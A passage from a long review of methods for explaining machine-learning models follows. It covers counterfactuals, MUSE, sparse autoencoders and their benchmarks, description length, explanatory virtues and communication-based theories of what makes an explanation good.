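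The mistake doesn't affect their verdict, since Alice still chooses her contrast by choosing *y′*. But it could give readers too much confidence in the results, because a GAN's training pushes it towards realistic examples and nothing in Wachter and colleagues' formula does. They show what can go wrong with a model that predicts law students' grades. One Black student had a college grade average of 3.3, an entrance exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. These are the changes that would have given her an average one:

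| Measure of distance | College grades | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, divided by *MAD* | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

For another student, measuring distance by squared changes produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4. Using absolute changes tends to alter fewer features. Two half-unit changes give a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for a single whole-unit change, but both options give a distance of 1 when Bob uses absolute values. Watson and Floridi describe this preference for few changes as a constraint, but it is only a tendency of the distance measure.

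The formula also fails for a yes/no feature if more than half of people share the same value, because *MAD* is then zero. Bob has to pick another scale for features such as race, and his choice can determine which explanation Alice gets. At the "white or wealthy" bank, changing either feature would get her the loan, so a program that returns only the closest counterfactual may never mention race. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, and warn that one that doesn't change race isn't evidence that race was irrelevant.

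### Did MUSE already consider the asker's interests?

Before Watson and Floridi published their verdict, a method called MUSE let users say which features interested them. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) present MUSE in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. It explains a whole model with rules on two levels. The outer conditions pick out a subgroup, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner ones describe how the model treats that subgroup. If a user names smoking and exercise, the outer conditions use only those features. The same team had offered this option in an earlier paper, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017).

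MUSE chooses a set of rules *R* to maximise a weighted sum of five rewards:

$$\max_R \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i f_i(R)$$

The rewards are for using few conditions, keeping the outer and inner features separate, avoiding overlapping rules, covering many cases and agreeing with the model. There are also limits on the numbers of rules, conditions and subgroups.

Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that their search gets at least about a fifth of the highest possible total. This guarantee is very weak because each penalty is subtracted from a huge constant. With 100 candidate conditions at each level, the reward for agreement starts at 10,000 points per person in the data. Twenty rules that were all wrong about everyone would lose only 20 of those points per person, keeping 99.8% of the reward.

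Thirty-three people answered questions about a neural network that diagnosed depression, using rules from MUSE or one of two other methods. Those with MUSE got 94.5% right and took 160 seconds per question. One of the other groups got 89.2% right in 231 seconds, and the other got 83.7% right in 369 seconds. Another 11 people saw MUSE explanations built around the features in each question, and they got 98.3% right in 78 seconds. If the first three groups were equal in size, the gain in accuracy over the first MUSE group amounts to only about two answers, but answering in about half the time is a substantial benefit. The researchers chose the features, though, so the experiment didn't test whether people know which ones to ask for.

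MUSE would help Alice understand the same bank, which lends to anyone white or wealthy. If she named race, every rule would have to include it, and she might learn that the bank lends to all white applicants but only to wealthy Black ones. In that sense, Watson and Floridi's verdict was too sweeping. But MUSE doesn't account for her options or utilities, so it can't identify race, rather than wealth, as the feature that matters to a lawsuit. It therefore helps only if she already suspects the right feature.

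### Measured comparisons

MUSE also did well on the trade-off between accuracy and length. Its rules averaged ten conditions each and matched the depression model on about 80% of cases, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20 conditions to do the same. Even ten is a lot for one rule, though, and an older method did about as well when Lakkaraju and colleagues counted rules rather than conditions.

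MUSE's accuracy varied with the data. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), its fidelity to a neural network was 0.88 on income data and 0.87 on COMPAS data, but only 0.72 to 0.75 on three text tasks. LIME scored highest on one dataset. It had an advantage in such tests because it can fit a new weighted sum of features for every case.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) tested explanations on data that differed from the data used to build them. MUSE's fidelity fell by 21–23%. LIME and SHAP lost somewhat less, probably because they also test the model on altered inputs. ROPE, which was designed to withstand such shifts, lost at most 7%. An explanation that looks accurate for a bank's current customers may therefore become misleading when the bank starts serving different ones.

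In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) plotted the accuracy of explanations against their number of features, for models that can give one case several labels, such as two emotions for a piece of music. The paper introduces FLEX, which explains each label with a weighted sum, and compares it with decision trees and with Lasso, a method for fitting short weighted sums. White measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that an explanation gives a higher score to a case the model assigned the label than to one it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

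With five features or fewer, the three methods were broadly competitive. On the music data, the trees' score fell from 0.858 with about three features to 0.764 with about 20, while FLEX's kept improving and reached 0.969 with all the features. But White fitted FLEX to the cases used to score it, and fitted the other two methods to separate cases. Extra features can raise a method's score on the cases it was fitted to just by matching chance patterns in them, so the curves don't establish that FLEX's longer explanations are more faithful.

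An explanation can also have a high AUC despite serious errors. On a genomics dataset, FLEX scored 0.981 when explaining a random forest, but only 36% of the labels it assigned were ones the forest had assigned. A decision tree with a single feature scored at least 0.993 on the same dataset.

These experiments, like de Oliveira and colleagues' tests of counterfactual programs, mostly compare similar kinds of explanation, so they give little basis for ranking a counterfactual against an anchor. They measure accuracy, length and sometimes people's predictions, but not how much an explanation helps someone make a decision.

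In the table below, "optimised" means that the method searches for the best score, and "constrained" means that it only has to meet a requirement. Relevance counts as constrained if the asker can restrict the explanation to her question.

| Method | Accuracy | Simplicity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Optimised near the asker's case | Constrained by a limit on features | Ignored |
| SHAP | Constrained: the values must add up to the gap from the baseline | Ignored | Ignored by default; constrained if she chooses the comparison group |
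| Anchors | Constrained by a minimum precision | Optimised indirectly, through coverage | Ignored |
| Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals | Constrained: the altered file must get roughly the desired output | Optimised indirectly, through distance | Constrained by her choice of outcome |
| MUSE | Optimised across the whole dataset | Optimised, with limits on size | Ignored by default; constrained if she names features |

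## How are explanations of a network's internal workings compared?

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals all describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the computation in between. A loan applicant's income and debts already have names, but the thousands of numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer don't. Researchers therefore first have to find parts of the computation that people can understand.

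A neuron combines the numbers it receives into one new number, its activation. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents one concept, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a group of neurons or features that together carry out a task. Many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the overlap between concepts that results when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

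### Rewriting activity as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this overlap. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few of them. In its basic form, it turns the activity *x* into feature strengths *h*, most of them zero, and then turns those back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

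$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is *λ* times the sum of the feature strengths, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. Suppose one description of some activity has an error of 4 and a total feature strength of 10, and another has an error of 1 and a total strength of 16. If *λ* is 0.3, the totals are 7 and 5.8, so the second description is better. If *λ* is 1, they are 14 and 17, so the first is better. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

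Researchers compare autoencoder designs by training each one at several settings and plotting its faithfulness against L0, the average number of active features. A common measure of faithfulness is the loss recovered. Suppose a language model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 12 if a researcher sets the activity in one layer to zero, and is 2.5 if she replaces that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Zeroing the layer adds 10 points of error, and the reconstruction recovers 9.5 of them, or 95%. If one design's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is more faithful at every number of active features, but if the curves cross, each design is more faithful over part of the range.

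A dictionary can do well on the curve without making the network easier to understand. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, by having a separate entry for every possible input. It would get the best possible score for both accuracy and sparsity, but reading it would be like reading a list of everything the network had ever computed.

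### Does a better curve mean better features?

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two small language models and scored them on eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature, then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
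| Sparse probing | Whether a handful of features is enough to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a feature such as "starts with S" fails on some words because other features have taken them over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some features removes knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
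| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing gender features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one class harms the detection of that class alone |

Designs with better curves did not reliably do better on the other measures. The clearest case was the Matryoshka design, which makes the first few features in the dictionary reconstruct the activity alone, then does the same with larger and larger sets, so that general concepts tend to come first. It ranked fifth of the seven designs on the curve with fewer than 100 active features, but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of 40 to 200.

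Absorption is one way that pursuing sparsity can lead an autoencoder to learn a worse set of concepts. Every pig is a mammal, so separate features for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active for a pig. The autoencoder can activate only one feature by instead learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig". In most designs, larger dictionaries made absorption worse, even though they improved reconstruction and automated interpretability.

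The best number of active features also depended on the measure. Interpretability was often better with few active features, while results on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise but decline to combine the measures into one score, because users have different priorities and any weights would be arbitrary.

### Testing the benchmarks

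Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, now look unsound. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests in the SAEBench suite, which Chanin had helped to create. Targeted probe perturbation was extremely noisy. With 50 features removed, the average score over five runs on the same autoencoder was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 removed, scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal had the same fault.

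Chanin also ran tests on artificial activity built from known features. A perfect dictionary made from those features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five.

Even the sounder tests often failed to separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each, and only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance. Four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. These measures separate designs most clearly, but SAEBench showed that they are a poor guide to the other scores.

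Artificial data give better evidence that reconstruction can mislead, because researchers can check a dictionary against the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) mixed 16,384 known features into 768 numbers. Some features tended to occur together, and some could be active only if a more general one was. Matryoshka recovered the true features best, even though it reconstructed the activity poorly. Matching Pursuit, a design that picks features one after another, had the best reconstruction but was poor at recovering the features. When the researchers made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved, but the features it learned matched the true ones less well.

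In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) agree with *SynthSAEBench* about reconstruction but not about which design is best. They mixed 3,200 independent features, some much more common than others, into 100 numbers. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activity, but one that keeps a fixed number of features for each input recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7% to 9%. Matryoshka's advantage in *SynthSAEBench* may come partly from the hierarchy built into those data, which suits its design. Nobody knows which of the two artificial datasets is more like a real language model.

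Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose features or activation patterns they had fixed, wholly or partly, at random values. On real language models, these baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly beat them on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). One baseline kept each feature's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within that limit, a feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to where it started, so it can learn quite a lot. Even so, the small gaps make a high score on these tests weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's real features.

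### The shortest description

Perhaps the number of active features is the wrong measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting the bits needed to send someone the description. If a dictionary has *D* features, L0 of them are active, and each strength takes *B* bits, the length is at most about

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

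The logarithm is the cost of saying which feature is active, and it grows with the dictionary. Here are three ways to describe the activity of GPT-2, an early language model, for one token (a word or part of a word), with 7 bits for each strength:

| Description | Active numbers | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The raw activity | 768 | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| A dictionary of 25,000 features | 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 |
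| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

The last description is by far the sparsest, but it is longer than the second because identifying the entry takes so many bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give its length as 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. Their conclusion still holds after the correction.) The comparison slightly favours the 25,000 features because they reproduce only 93% of the variation in the activity, while the other two descriptions are exact.

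The same thing can happen with just two concepts. Suppose 20% of texts are in French and 20% are about law, independently of each other. One dictionary has a feature for each concept. Another splits them into "French but not law", "law but not French" and "French law", so that at most one is ever active. Saying whether a feature with probability *p* is active takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

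bits. The first dictionary has 0.40 active features on average and needs 2*H*(0.2) = 1.44 bits. The second has only 0.36 but needs 2*H*(0.16) + *H*(0.04) = 1.51 bits. Sparsity therefore favours the split and description length doesn't. If 18% of all texts were both French and legal, the split dictionary would need only 0.96 bits, and "French law" would deserve a feature of its own.

This result depends on sending each feature separately. A more efficient code could use the fact that the three split features are never active together, and both dictionaries would then need the same number of bits because they carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate coding because they think people can understand features only if each makes sense without the others.

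The researchers tested the idea on the MNIST digits by comparing autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned features that looked like whole digits, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned strokes, the level of abstraction Alice asked for in the explanation game. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye and used only one simple dataset.

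Ayonrinde and colleagues also leave the dictionary out of the description length, because the sender transmits it only once and its share of the total shrinks as more data follow. But a person who wants to understand the features still has to learn what they mean, which is a lot of work with 25,000 definitions. The explanation game leaves out Bob's definitions in the same way.

### Explanatory virtues

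Two teams analysed how a network does the same algebraic task, and their explanations seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that mechanistic interpretability needs general standards for choosing between explanations. They collect "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, from four accounts in the philosophy of science:

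| Account | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | The explanation makes the data probable, makes precise predictions and was plausible beforehand. It also connects separate observations. |
| Thomas Kuhn's | It is accurate, consistent, broad in scope and simple, and it predicts new data. Kuhn called the last of these fruitfulness. |
| David Deutsch's, building on Karl Popper's | Evidence could refute it, and nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. |
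| Nomological (Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's) | It appeals to general laws. |

Most of the virtues have formulas. Co-explanation, for example, is the extra probability an explanation gives to observations together, beyond what it gives them one by one:

$$CoEx(E) = \log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose two parts of a network each switch on for half of all inputs. An explanation in which they are unrelated gives a 25% chance that both are on. A second explanation, in which one circuit controls both, gives a 50% chance. When both are on, the second explanation scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit for co-explanation and the first scores zero.

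Ayonrinde and Jaburi then assess four methods. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activity into groups, is simple and testable but usually inaccurate, and it doesn't describe a mechanism. Sparse autoencoders are more accurate, and the same dictionary of features has to explain many inputs. But they are too easy to adjust, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason. Circuit explanations make testable claims about interventions, although Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. But researchers usually study circuits one at a time, so these explanations do little to connect different behaviours or reveal general laws.

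The fourth method, compact proofs, is the best. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy without any understanding, but it would take an enormous amount of computing. A good explanation lets her skip most of that work and still prove a bound close to the true accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity then forms a Pareto frontier, with the tightness of the bound on one axis and the amount of computing the proof takes on the other. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for large models.

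The assessments are the judgements of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who have a stake in the results because Jaburi has worked on compact proofs and Ayonrinde on description length. The virtues also overlap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise its log-accuracy minus its complexity, so that virtue combines two others. They regard simplicity as one of the most important virtues, but admit that the field has not settled how to measure it.

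### Were neurons readable all along?

All this work on dictionaries assumes that neurons are poor units. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that assumption in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

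Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations can mean different things.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The margin of error is about four percentage points, but the result also depends on what counts as one meaning.

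Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. "Pointed outline" seems a fair description of the image neuron because it correctly includes the flames. A single description is harder to justify for a language neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The neuron's history may explain why it responds to all three, but a short label for them seems rather like "redow", the invented word for "red or yellow".

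More evidence for neurons comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that the neurons in a language model's standard hidden layers are as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's features, and used them to trace circuits. Even a neuron with several unrelated functions might not be much of a problem for someone explaining a single output, if it rarely performs more than one of them at once.

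If these findings hold for large models, one part of the trade-off mostly disappears. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are the network's own parts, so an autoencoder that needs as many active features would lose accuracy without gaining sparsity. But researchers still have to describe what each neuron does, and a description like "responds to pointed outlines" is short because it leaves out the exceptions. In a circuit of 50 neuron poles, Cammarata's figures suggest that about five would have no single main function. Nanda also doubts that researchers could show such an explanation to be complete, because a neuron may do something different in combination with others.

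### Who is the explanation for?

Most of these comparisons use measures that don't depend on who is asking for the explanation, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to relevance when they count usefulness in practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness. But their formula for fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to future data, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants to do. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's test with a toxic language model is an exception, because it started from a decision.

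SAEBench accounts for relevance through the choice of tasks. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge of biology can look at the unlearning score, and one who wants a fairer classifier would look for a sound test of removing bias. On several such tasks, however, simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary classifiers on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features. These classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. F1 combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

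An auditor who knows which concept she is looking for and has labelled examples of it should probably train a classifier. An autoencoder's dictionary of features could be more useful if she doesn't know what to look for, because the autoencoder can learn concepts that nobody has named. SAEBench's tests of specific concepts provide little evidence about that use, because they all start from concepts the researchers had already chosen.

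## Do the several goals reduce to one?

The explanation game scores accuracy, simplicity and relevance separately, but Alice may care about all three because they help her make a good decision. An inaccurate explanation can mislead her, a complicated one takes her more effort to understand, and an irrelevant one doesn't help her choose. Perhaps Bob only needs to ask how much an explanation would help her decide.

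Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) develop this idea into a formal theory in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They define a good explanation as one that helps the listener achieve her goals, and argue that the familiar virtues of explanation follow from this definition. Philosophers usually list these virtues instead, and disagree about how much each one counts.

Their theory adapts a model of conversation from linguistics and psychology. With Alice as the listener and Bob as the speaker, it has three parts:

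1. A literal Alice takes Bob at his word. She begins with several possible causal situations, each with a probability. When she hears "this happened because *X* = *x*", she rules out every situation in which *X* = *x* was not a cause.
2. Bob knows which situation is actual. He predicts what the literal Alice would do after each possible message, and picks the message with the best result, minus its cost in effort.
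3. A pragmatic Alice knows that Bob chooses this way, so she also learns from what he didn't say.

In symbols, with *s* for a situation, *m* for a message, *a* for an action and *R* for Alice's reward:

$$P_0(s \mid m) \propto P(s)\,\mathbf{1}[m \text{ is true in } s]$$

$$U(m,s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid m)\,R(a,s)$$

$$Goodness(m,s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\,R(a,s) - \sum_a \pi_{prior}(a)\,R(a,s)$$

Here *π*₀ is the probability that the literal Alice takes an action, and *π* and *π*<sub>prior</sub> are the corresponding probabilities for the pragmatic Alice and for an Alice who has heard nothing. Bob maximises *U*(*m*, *s*) − *Cost*(*m*). Like Benz's approach, the formula uses the actual situation, so an explanation doesn't score well just because it raises Alice's hopes.

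### A fire with two causes

A thatched house burns down during a drought. Alice knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them caused the fire. She thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only the thatch matters, only the drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough.

Bob doesn't know why she is asking, so he imagines that she is playing what Harding and colleagues call a manipulation game. She picks one factor to change, and her score is the probability that changing it would affect whether a house burns. Suppose 20% of houses have thatch and there is a drought 80% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters only during a drought, so that choice scores 0.8.

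| Alice changes | Only thatch matters | Only drought matters | A fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roof | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The drought | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose a fire in fact needs both a thatched roof and a drought. If Bob says "because the roof was thatched", the literal Alice rules out the second column. Changing the roof then has an expected score of (1 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67, and changing the drought has (0 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.33. She picks the roof and actually gets 0.8. If Bob blames the drought, she picks the drought and gets 0.2, so he should cite the roof. If either cause alone had been enough, the two results would swap and he should cite the drought.

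When a pragmatic Alice hears about the roof, she concludes that either only thatch matters or a fire needs both thatch and drought. She picks the roof and gets 0.8. Without an explanation, she would have chosen at random and averaged 0.5. The roof explanation therefore has a goodness of 0.3, and the drought explanation has −0.3.

### Which virtues emerge?

Bob cites the rarer cause when a fire needs both causes and the more common one when either is enough, even though these formulas have no term for rarity. Harding and colleagues derive several other preferences in a similar way.

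If Bob could say "the fire needed both", Alice would still change the roof and get 0.8, so he should give the shorter explanation if it takes less effort. But extra detail can be worth the effort. In another example, two roommates drank someone's milk, and she wants to confront whoever did it. With Harding and colleagues' payoffs, naming both roommates is worth 0.5 more to her than naming one, if she breaks ties at random.

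Mentioning a cause the listener already knows usually adds nothing, but it can sometimes rule out another cause. Suppose she arrives late to meet a friend and finds him cross. She knows her lateness is one reason, but worries that he is also cross because she forgot his birthday. If someone tells her "because you were late", she can infer that the birthday wasn't a cause, since otherwise the speaker would have mentioned it.

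The right level of abstraction can also follow from a single goal. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red. The explanation "because the target is red" leaves fewer possible rules for the pigeon's behavior than "because the target is scarlet", so it is more useful to someone buying targets.

However, not all the virtues come from usefulness alone. The requirement to cite a cause comes from the assumed meaning of "because", and the preference for short explanations comes from a cost term that Harding and colleagues add to the formula. The manipulation game rewards causes that work across many background conditions, so it partly builds in the preference for such causes.

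One of their examples works only if the listener makes mistakes. A man is deciding whether to replace his thatched roof, and they argue that hearing about thatch helps him more than hearing about drought. But with their payoffs and equal starting probabilities, he should replace the roof whichever explanation he hears, and even if he hears none.

### Do people explain things this way?

The predictions about rare and common causes fit experiments fairly well. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, showed people two balls that each had to pass a blocker before it could knock a third ball through a gate. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got through, and participants chose which to cite as the cause. Other participants saw two employees set off a motion detector, one of them against the boss's orders.

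Among 154 people, 89% cited the unusual or forbidden event when the outcome needed both causes, compared with 32% when either cause alone was enough. In a second experiment, with 143 people, the figures were 87% and 33%.

People also learned from other people's choice of cause. In the second experiment, they heard an explanation without knowing whether the outcome needed both causes. They rated their confidence that it did from 0 to 100, averaging 74 when the explanation cited the unusual cause and 27 when it cited the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues used Bayes's theorem to predict 72.5 and 27.5 from participants' own choices, but the second prediction should be 0.13/(0.13 + 0.67), or about 16. People therefore inferred less than they could have from explanations that cited the normal cause. *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) also found that people came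 closer to working out a hidden rule when they heard selected causes than when they only saw outcomes.

The theory does not explain the whole pattern. In the fire example, the two causes swap places exactly, so people should prefer the common cause when either is enough as strongly as they prefer the rare cause when both are needed. With the balls, which had the same 80% and 20% chances, 93% cited the rare cause when both were needed, but only 73% cited the common one when either was enough. In the second experiment, 44 of the 143 people cited the abnormal cause in both cases. These experiments also came before the theory, so they are weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would be.

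In a later experiment that tested usefulness more directly, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024, *Do as I explain*) had 590 people play a game with two switches. A teammate who was about to change one switch asked why they had won or lost a point in the last round. Participants could cite either switch or say that both explanations were equally good. Across 12 conditions, a model in which people cared only about relevance had a correlation of 0.61 with their choices, compared with 0.47 for a model with only accuracy and 0.81 for a model with both.

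This is evidence for two goals, from a team that includes all three creators of the single-goal theory. But the experiment defined accuracy narrowly. Because both switches were on, the researchers counted only "equally good" as accurate, although naming one switch would also have been true. Participants may have answered "equally good" to avoid singling out one cause, or because they had no preference.

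A single score can work well when everyone knows the goal. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective explanations support planning under uncertainty*, collected 1,200 explanations of how to navigate 24 maps and scored them by how efficient and reliable the resulting routes were. People found the high-scoring explanations more helpful and navigated better with them.

### Can a false explanation be a good one?

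A message can be useful without being true. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated a speaker with the same usefulness objective as Bob. The listener had to choose one of three objects, whose values depended on their shape and colour, and the speaker could send one message about the value of a shape or colour. The speaker told the truth only 36% of the time. For example, if a circle was the best choice, it might claim that circles were worth 2 when they were worth 1. Because the speaker could send only one message, an exaggeration could make up for things the listener didn't know.

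The listener's average reward was 1.28 with the useful speaker, compared with 0.54 when the speaker always told the truth. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of lying, because the truthful speaker picked true messages at random. Across all the choices the listener might have faced, the useful speaker's messages did slightly worse, at 0.52. When the speaker planned for a wider range of choices, it became more truthful.

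Accuracy can therefore follow from usefulness if the asker will use an explanation for many decisions. But Alice may only want to decide whether to sue one bank. Harding and colleagues' formula for Bob's choice doesn't require his message to be true. They could add that requirement, but accuracy would then be a separate condition. They build on the model in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), which assigns separate utilities to the listener's beliefs and actions.

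### Counting everything in bits

Information theory offers another common currency. The information bottleneck looks for a summary *Z* that contains little information about an input *X* but a lot about an output *Y*. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) gives the quantity to minimise as

$$I(X,Z) - \beta\, I(Z,Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A larger *β* gives more weight to information about the output.

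Researchers have turned this into several kinds of explanation:

- For texts, *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* makes the summary a selection of sentences, because an unrestricted summary is usually a list of numbers that nobody can read.
- *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) adds noise to a trained network's internal activity and looks for the information that the prediction still needs.
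- VIBI, which *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes, trains a separate explainer that works with any model.

Bits leave out what Alice wants to do. Take the bank that lends to anyone white or wealthy, with four equally large groups of applicants:

| Summary | Bits about the applicant | Bits about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1 | 0.31 |
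| Race | 1 | 0.31 |
| Wealth and race | 2 | 0.81 |
| Whether the bank refuses her | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The summaries based on wealth and race have the same ratio, although only the one based on race would help Alice win a lawsuit. The last summary has the best ratio but explains nothing, just as the variable "one-like" explains nothing about the digit classifier. Restricting summaries to the model's inputs excludes the last one, but someone has to impose that restriction.

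Bits are also a poor measure of effort, because even the rule about prime application numbers uses at most one bit. *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) penalises a model for the information it uses about each input but lets the model combine that information in complicated ways.

The bottleneck doesn't remove the trade-off either, because someone has to choose *β*. *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* varies *β* and plots the resulting frontier between error and information used. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) connects the bottleneck to minimum description length, where the analyst also has to choose a limit on the length of a description before looking for the lowest error.

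### Reasons to keep the scores apart

To calculate how good an explanation is, Bob needs to know Alice's probabilities, her reward for every action in every situation, how reliably she picks the best action, and how much effort each message takes her, measured in the same units as her rewards. Small errors can reverse the result. In the milk example, naming both roommates is better if the extra effort is 0.4 and worse if it is 0.6.

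The manipulation game is meant for cases in which Bob doesn't know Alice's decision, but it can lead him to cite the wrong cause. Suppose 80% of the bank's applicants are wealthy and 30% are white. Changing an applicant's wealth affects the bank's decision only if she isn't white, as 70% aren't. Changing her race affects it only if she isn't wealthy, as 20% aren't. Bob would therefore cite wealth, even though Alice is thinking of suing and needs to know about race.

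*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) discusses relevance theory, which treats relevance as a function of effect and effort, so simplicity is already part of relevance. On this view, speakers can be relevant without computing how relevant they are. That is plausible for two friends talking, but a program that chooses explanations for a bank needs a measure of relevance that it can compute.

Separate scores only partly solve this problem, because Watson and Floridi's relevance score also requires Alice's utilities. But Bob can measure accuracy and simplicity without them, and he doesn't have to decide how much accuracy a minute of her time is worth.

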